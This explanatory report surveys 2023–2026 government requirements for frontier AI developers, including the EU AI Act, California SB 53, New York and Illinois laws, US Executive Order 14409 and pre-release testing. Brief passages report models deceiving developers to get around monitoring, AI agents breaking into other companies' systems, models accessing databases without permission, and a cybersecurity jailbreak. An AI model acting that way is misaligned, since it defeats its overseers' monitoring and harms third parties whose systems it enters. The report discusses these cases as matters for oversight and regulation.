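# Converging AI requirements across governments: security, pre-release review, provenance, sovereignty and assurance

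## What are governments now asking of AI developers, and how did it come to this?

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders, standards and voluntary agreements through which governments try to influence how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as hiring or policing. A newer part concerns the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments disagree about how heavily to regulate these companies, but the United States, the European Union, China and others now ask them for similar things in six areas: security, pre-release review, human control, provenance, sovereignty and assurance. "Control infrastructure" is an umbrella label for all six, not a legal term.

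### The six requirements

Security means protecting a model from theft and sabotage, especially its weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The EU requires makers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against theft and misuse, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported.

In a pre-release review, a government or its agent examines a model before the public gets it. Such review is voluntary in the United States. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may give federal agencies access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

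Human control means that people can supervise, correct and stop a model. For example, California's frontier AI statute, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires developers to tell the state within 15 days if they discover that a model has deceived them to get around monitoring. The rule applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

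Provenance is information about where content came from and whether AI made or altered it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in summer 2026, says this requirement is scheduled to start on 2 December 2026 for certain existing systems.

Sovereignty requirements are rules that AI, data or computing must be located in, owned from or controlled from a given jurisdiction. A US law of July 2025 restricts "prohibited foreign entities" in the AI supply chain and tightens domestic sourcing rules, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Pax Silica, a US initiative, is less strict. The National (2026) describes it as a way to unite countries with advanced technology companies, and its declaration only encourages partnership in areas including chips, minerals and frontier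 models, according to the text published by the Government of Lithuania. Sovereignty differs somewhat from the other requirements, since a safe model can still fail a sovereignty rule because of the country it comes from.

Assurance is evidence from testing, audit or certification that a developer's claims about a system are true. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as designed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An audit that satisfies one government may not satisfy another. In *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, urged governments to set up ways of recognising each other's audits and certificates.

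### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

Most of these requirements began as promises by AI companies. In July 2023, several leading companies made the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to let outsiders attack their models in tests, guard unreleased weights, help users recognise AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could do. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The document covers security, provenance and outside testing, but not government review before release or where suppliers come from.

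The EU went straight to legislation. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it did not change the Act's core obligations.

The US federal government moved away from AI regulation in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January and in December told federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, as Ropes & Gray recount. In between, California enacted Senate Bill 53.

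In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find highly complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company initially limited access to a small group of organisations. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. Trump made the change reluctantly. Less than two weeks earlier he had declined to sign a draft whose only substantive difference was that it gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30.

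Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses Trump's title for it, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The one-page agreement sets out four layers of safeguards, among them checks by evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive,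 Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

An administration that came in to deregulate ended up, within two years, with promises that overlap heavily with those of 2023. The June order is narrower, dealing almost entirely with cybersecurity, whereas the Biden list also covered bias, discrimination and privacy.

### Six instruments, from pledge to permit

The same request, in the same words, can mean very different things from two governments, because the consequences of refusing depend on the instrument each government uses to make it. The table lists these instruments roughly from weakest to strongest.

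| Instrument | Whom it binds | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies that choose to sign | No legal penalty; bad publicity, perhaps an annoyed government |
| Platform terms | Anyone who wants to use the platform, app store or model | Removal or loss of access |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | The developer must show compliance some other way, or lose the contract |
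| Procurement condition | Companies that sell to the government | No government contract |
| Statute with fines | Every company that fits the legal definition | Fines, lawsuits or orders from a regulator |
| Approval before launch | Every company that wants to offer the product | The product cannot lawfully launch |

The Joint Commitment is the least binding of these measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Refusing can still hurt a developer. The National observes that the White House "has not hesitated to take a regulatory approach" to Anthropic, which had resisted pressure to remove protections from its technology. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly worries that agencies might use their early access to models under the June order to extract concessions that no statute requires.

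Platform terms are private contracts, so a company can change them overnight without legislation. Anthropic limited Mythos in this way, and organisations outside the chosen group did not get the model.

A technical standard describes how to do something properly, and its influence comes from the laws that rely on it. In the EU, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without such standards, companies have to guess how to comply. The standards for the AI Act ran late, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists that delay among the reasons legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

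Governments can use procurement to make demands of AI developers without regulating them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the Trump administration's main AI strategy as applying primarily to government, not to the private sector. But the government also buys AI from private vendors, and one of the administration's stated priorities was to keep what it calls "woke" AI out of federal agencies. A vendor that does not comply loses those sales but can still sell to everyone else.

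Developers cannot decline requirements set by statute. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that misses a required filing, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices or breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A "large" developer is one with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company in that class. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of global turnover for general-purpose models. The top rate of 7% reported by The Star applies to prohibited uses of AI.

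The strictest requirement is approval before launch, where a developer can't release a service until the government agrees. China requires this for chatbots and other AI services offered to the public. In the United States, section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 explicitly rules out reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

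More binding rules on protecting model weights are not always more demanding. The 2023 pledge was fairly specific, committing companies to limit access to weights to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. California's statute is enforceable but lets developers decide which protections to adopt. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights, and then follow it. Because the company in effect writes the rule that the state enforces, fear of a fine gives it a reason to promise less.

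### Computation as a legal trigger

A law for frontier developers has to define them, and most legislators have done so by the amount of computation used to train their models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define this as the total number of operations performed in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25.

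Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). It then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A company can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria it should consider, including benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

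California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, the figure in the Biden order that Trump revoked. It is also more rigid, with no procedure for a developer to argue for an exemption or for the state to include a smaller model. But California counts all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every modification. They accept, however, that such modifications can make a model significantly more capable.

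Computation is attractive as a measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy" because capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk, and computation is one step further removed. The paper recommends using it to decide which models deserve attention, but never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

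The compute threshold errs in both directions. Because it is fixed, it captures more models that are far from the frontier as companies train ever larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Capturing so many models fits poorly with the AI Act's own reasoning, because *Recital 111* (Mishcon de Reya) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that changes every few months.

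Meanwhile, dangerous models can fall below the computation thresholds. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026). A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would drop below the European threshold in about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable capabilities with substantially less computation.

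A model can also do more computing after training, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more computation per answer and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. This would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but the price may not matter to someone who needs only one successful cyberattack. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the threshold rules he surveys imposes any duty based on computation after training, and concludes that thresholds are useful only as a first screen. This is slightly unfair to the EU, where the Commission's power to designate models by capability could in principle close the gap.

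It is unclear whether the EU will change its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it, partly to spare local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

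The US federal government no longer uses computation to decide which models to cover. Under the June order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified test. This is closer to what officials worry about, but because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and nobody outside government can check the answer. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions. Senate Bill 53 requires it to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A classified benchmark does badly on both criteria, while a count of operations does reasonably well on the first.

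## What must a frontier developer write down, publish and file?

Five laws impose mainly documentation duties on a developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds: the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois act of 2026 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. All five require the developer to assess severe risks and report on how it manages them, but none requires it to wait for a regulator to approve the model.

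### Who has to comply

| Law | Who owes the full set of documents | Main documents | Who receives them | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP), whatever their revenue | Safety framework, model report, technical documentation | AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million a year | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | January 2026 |
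| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit report | The public; the state emergency agency and Attorney General | January 2027 for the disclosure statement, January 2028 for the framework and audit |
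| South Korea AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10^26 FLOP that also meet tests of how advanced and risky they are | Results of risk assessment and risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026 |

The AI Act also places lighter duties on providers of ordinary general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines identify by a much lower training compute figure, 10^23 FLOP. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

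The American revenue test spares small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and publish only seven basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. California's legislators acknowledge in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. However, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a wider definition would put unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

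### The European procedure, from framework to model report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

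A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. It must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of that notification, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets out when in development the company will run quick tests, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as capabilities grow, and who is responsible. It also includes a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk.

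The company next identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could arise.

Then the company evaluates the model. Testers have to try hard to draw out its abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If criminals could give the model extra tools, for example, the testers should too. The company uses the tests and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The Code allows estimates in words or numbers.

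The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined in advance, at least partly by capability. A hypothetical tier might be "can guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen". The company has to leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again. This is the strictest part of the Code, but the company sets the limit itself because the Code doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable.

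A company must give the AI Office its model report by the day it releases the model. The report describes the model, gives the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what a test score meant. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company may file the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it files an interim version on time. A company generally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

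### California's version, written for the public

SB 53 also requires a framework, plus a document for each new model. The framework covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and then do what it described. The statute sets no minimum for any of them.

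| | EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and other large-scale risks the company identifies | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property, through weapons, unsupervised crime or loss of control |
| Who sees the framework | AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks | Everyone, with redactions |
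| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; AI Office receives updates within five business days | Yearly review; company publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days |
| Document for each model | Model report | Transparency report |
| When it is due | By release, with a possible extension of 15 business days | By release |
| Evidence in it | Methods, results, samples of test output, reasons for accepting the risk | Summaries of risk assessments and results, and of how far outside evaluators took part |
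| If the risk is too high | The company must not go ahead until it meets its own criteria | The company must do whatever its framework promises |

The European and Californian rules differ mainly in who sees the documents. European officials see a great deal that the public does not, while in California the state and the public read mostly the same documents, in redacted form. California lets companies remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

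California requires one document that goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This is useful because a company may run a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a report issued at release would miss that period. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

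A company can satisfy much of both regimes with the same work. Under SB 53, it can publish the required information in a system card, the long technical report that developers usually publish with a new model.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier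 AI*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

The regulator may matter most. New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office within the department will do the rulemaking. If the published frameworks are vague, the office could require more detail without waiting for the legislature.

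The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's ten subjects almost word for word and adds to them. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other states requires, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois is also the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complied with the documentation rules, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

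From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement is closer to business registration than to model licensing. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

Tougher American bills have mostly failed. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests, a means of shutting models down and yearly audits. It passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws with the EU's, finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. The similarity between the three states' laws is therefore weaker evidence of agreement about safety, because they require what the large companies were largely doing already,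 with Illinois's audit as the main exception.

South Korea's law is the shortest on this subject. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires operators of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the article does not require them to publish anything.

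### How good are the published frameworks?

Of the three state laws, only California's has been in force long enough to assess its first year, and the state has published little about it. The state's first report on incidents, with company names removed, is not due until January 2027, so for now outsiders can judge the law mainly by the companies' own documents.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), observes that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and accessed external databases without permission. The report calls the law a "critical first step", but several basic questions are still open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. The report also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious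 incidents. The statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify.

The Carnegie group knows the law well but is not detached from it. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the law's "trust but verify" reasoning, and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is a more surprising supporter. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

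The frameworks look weak on detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young field, and the scores date from just before SB 53 took effect. It is harder to excuse the companies for scoring below what they could have achieved by copying one another's best practices.

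The documents are also hard to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of them share the same broad parts but differ widely within those parts. Unlike most others, xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores to decide when a model was dangerous. NVIDIA and Cohere gave more attention to risks in particular fields of use. A reader cannot tell which of two companies would act first if one's threshold is a test score and the other's is a sentence about helping a novice build a weapon. SB 53 does little about this because it specifies the subjects to cover but lets each company choose how to measure them.

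### Paperwork without safety?

Critics who agree on little else fault these laws for relying on paperwork. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, object to state bills that impose complex and costly administrative processes. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, wants much stricter regulation and complains that developers write the disclosures themselves, underestimate the threats and leave out important facts. Moses adds that current law sets no standard a frontier model must meet before release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

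SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the change and a justification, so a company could lower its standards every year and still comply. Developers are under commercial pressure to do this. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like a profit maximiser to keep the resources it needs at the frontier.

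Ziosi and colleagues reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write good safety standards. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. Disclosure gives them evidence in the meantime. It also makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before 2026 a company could quietly drop a safety promise, but now it must announce the change publicly and explain it within 30 days.

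This is a good defence of having such laws, but a weaker one of the documents they currently produce. Evidence helps future legislators only if they can check it and compare it across companies, and the American frameworks are hard to compare. The EU's model report should be easier to compare and check because it includes methods, results and samples of test output. But its main reader is the AI Office, so outside researchers cannot find the mistakes that officials miss.

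### Can Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has to override it (pre-emption) or a court has to strike it down.

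A court challenge could rest on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars states from excessively burdening trade with other states. Perault and Ramaswamy contend that bills like California's and New York's risk violating it, because many such laws impose costs outside the state that far exceed their benefits within it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. Six months after the order, states were still increasing their regulation of AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

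Congress has not helped the administration so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A newer bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft would also make independent assessment compulsory, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

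Supporters of federal pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of state rules. Thierer, in testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, urged Congress to act promptly and accused states of importing European-style regulation. Differences between state rules are not yet much of a problem for frontier developers, because the three state laws are so alike. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of these companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would create a national rule without Congress. A federal law could still replace it, but the president favours light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push any bill in that direction.

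California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois goes further and treats a company as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, but that standard must also include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. No federal law currently requires such audits of frontier developers, so no company has used the Illinois provision yet.

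## Who tests American and British models before release, and can they stop one?

The EU and the American states leave most testing to developers and ask for the results. The US and British governments also test some frontier models themselves before release. The testers are CAISI, a small unit of the US Commerce Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service; and Britain's AISI. None of them has the legal power to block a release. But in June 2026 the US government held back two models by other means, and critics have since argued that American developers in effect need a licence.

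### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, deals with new models. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies that the departments had to consult.

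A developer can ask whether a model is covered while it is still under development. If it is, the government gets its 30 days of access first, and then the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before criminals have the same tool. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get such help.

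The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access, so a company could follow the procedure and still wait months before releasing the model publicly.

The order contains no pass mark and no procedure for refusing a model if officials dislike what they find, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. It also gives developers little protection, because its final section creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could not use the order to sue if officials kept its model for 40 days.

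The 30-day limit looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long a good test takes. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days in the abandoned May draft to 14, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the departments must consult.

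### What CAISI and AISI get to see

CAISI was testing models well before the order. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements and had recently renegotiated them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, though Meta is not among these five.

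By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes hand over a version with its safeguards reduced. This helps testers measure what the model can do, because a normal version may refuse to write an attack program, and they would then learn only how often it refuses.

AISI began in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, and it too has relied on companies for access to their models. In late 2024 it and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before release. Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development, and compared o1 with earlier models. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available challenges and the best earlier model solved 35%, a difference of only four challenges. Because the challenges were public, o1's training data might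 also have included some of the solutions, a problem that a classified benchmark avoids.

Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the June order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CAISI can still tell a company what it found. But without a public report, a customer, a foreign government or a member of Congress has no way of knowing whether the company acted on the findings.

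### Two models the government held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It limited Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, to trusted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice the whole public lost access, probably because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

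The government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that affected cybersecurity. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

OpenAI had meanwhile been planning an open launch of GPT-5.6. It had already shown the White House the model's capabilities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Altman told staff that this limited release was "not our preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad launch on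 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Already public for three days | Days before launch |
| What the government used | Export controls | A request |
| Reason made public | A jailbreak affecting cybersecurity | None beyond the request itself |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

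Neither case was a 30-day review under the order. The framework for those reviews did not exist yet, and Fable 5 was already on sale. The government's power to stop a model came from export control law, which is unrelated to testing. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not say what the final version contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over it with a larger group of companies. Microsoft took part, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation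 framework* (2026). Nvidia also took part, and the discussion covered open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order. The framework should set the terms on which officials handle a model, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, the developer's intellectual property and protection against insiders, and determine who the trusted partners are. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, a review would be much like an existing CAISI test with the NSA's benchmark added.

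There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified: if it were published, attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models specifically to pass it. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. The order does not classify them, and the White House did not claim that it does. An official told Axios only that the administration had no obligation to "broadcast them to everyone".

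This secrecy favours the large companies. More than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan notes that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small company with a model that is unusually good at hacking therefore has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having read its terms, while its largest competitors know them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a sensible compromise. The detailed tests would stay classified, but the government would publish a rough screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers could tell whether a review is likely.

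### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and has told at least one company when it could launch. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic were a warning to every other developer, and OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later showed that the warning had worked.

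The government also has leverage as a customer, because a company that wants federal business has reason to agree to a review even if it thinks the review is pointless. The Defense Department has been in dispute with Anthropic since February over a contract for AI services on classified systems, and the administration has designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract with the department during the dispute.

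Secrecy makes this leverage easier to abuse. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that delays one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the worry is that nobody outside would find out if it did.

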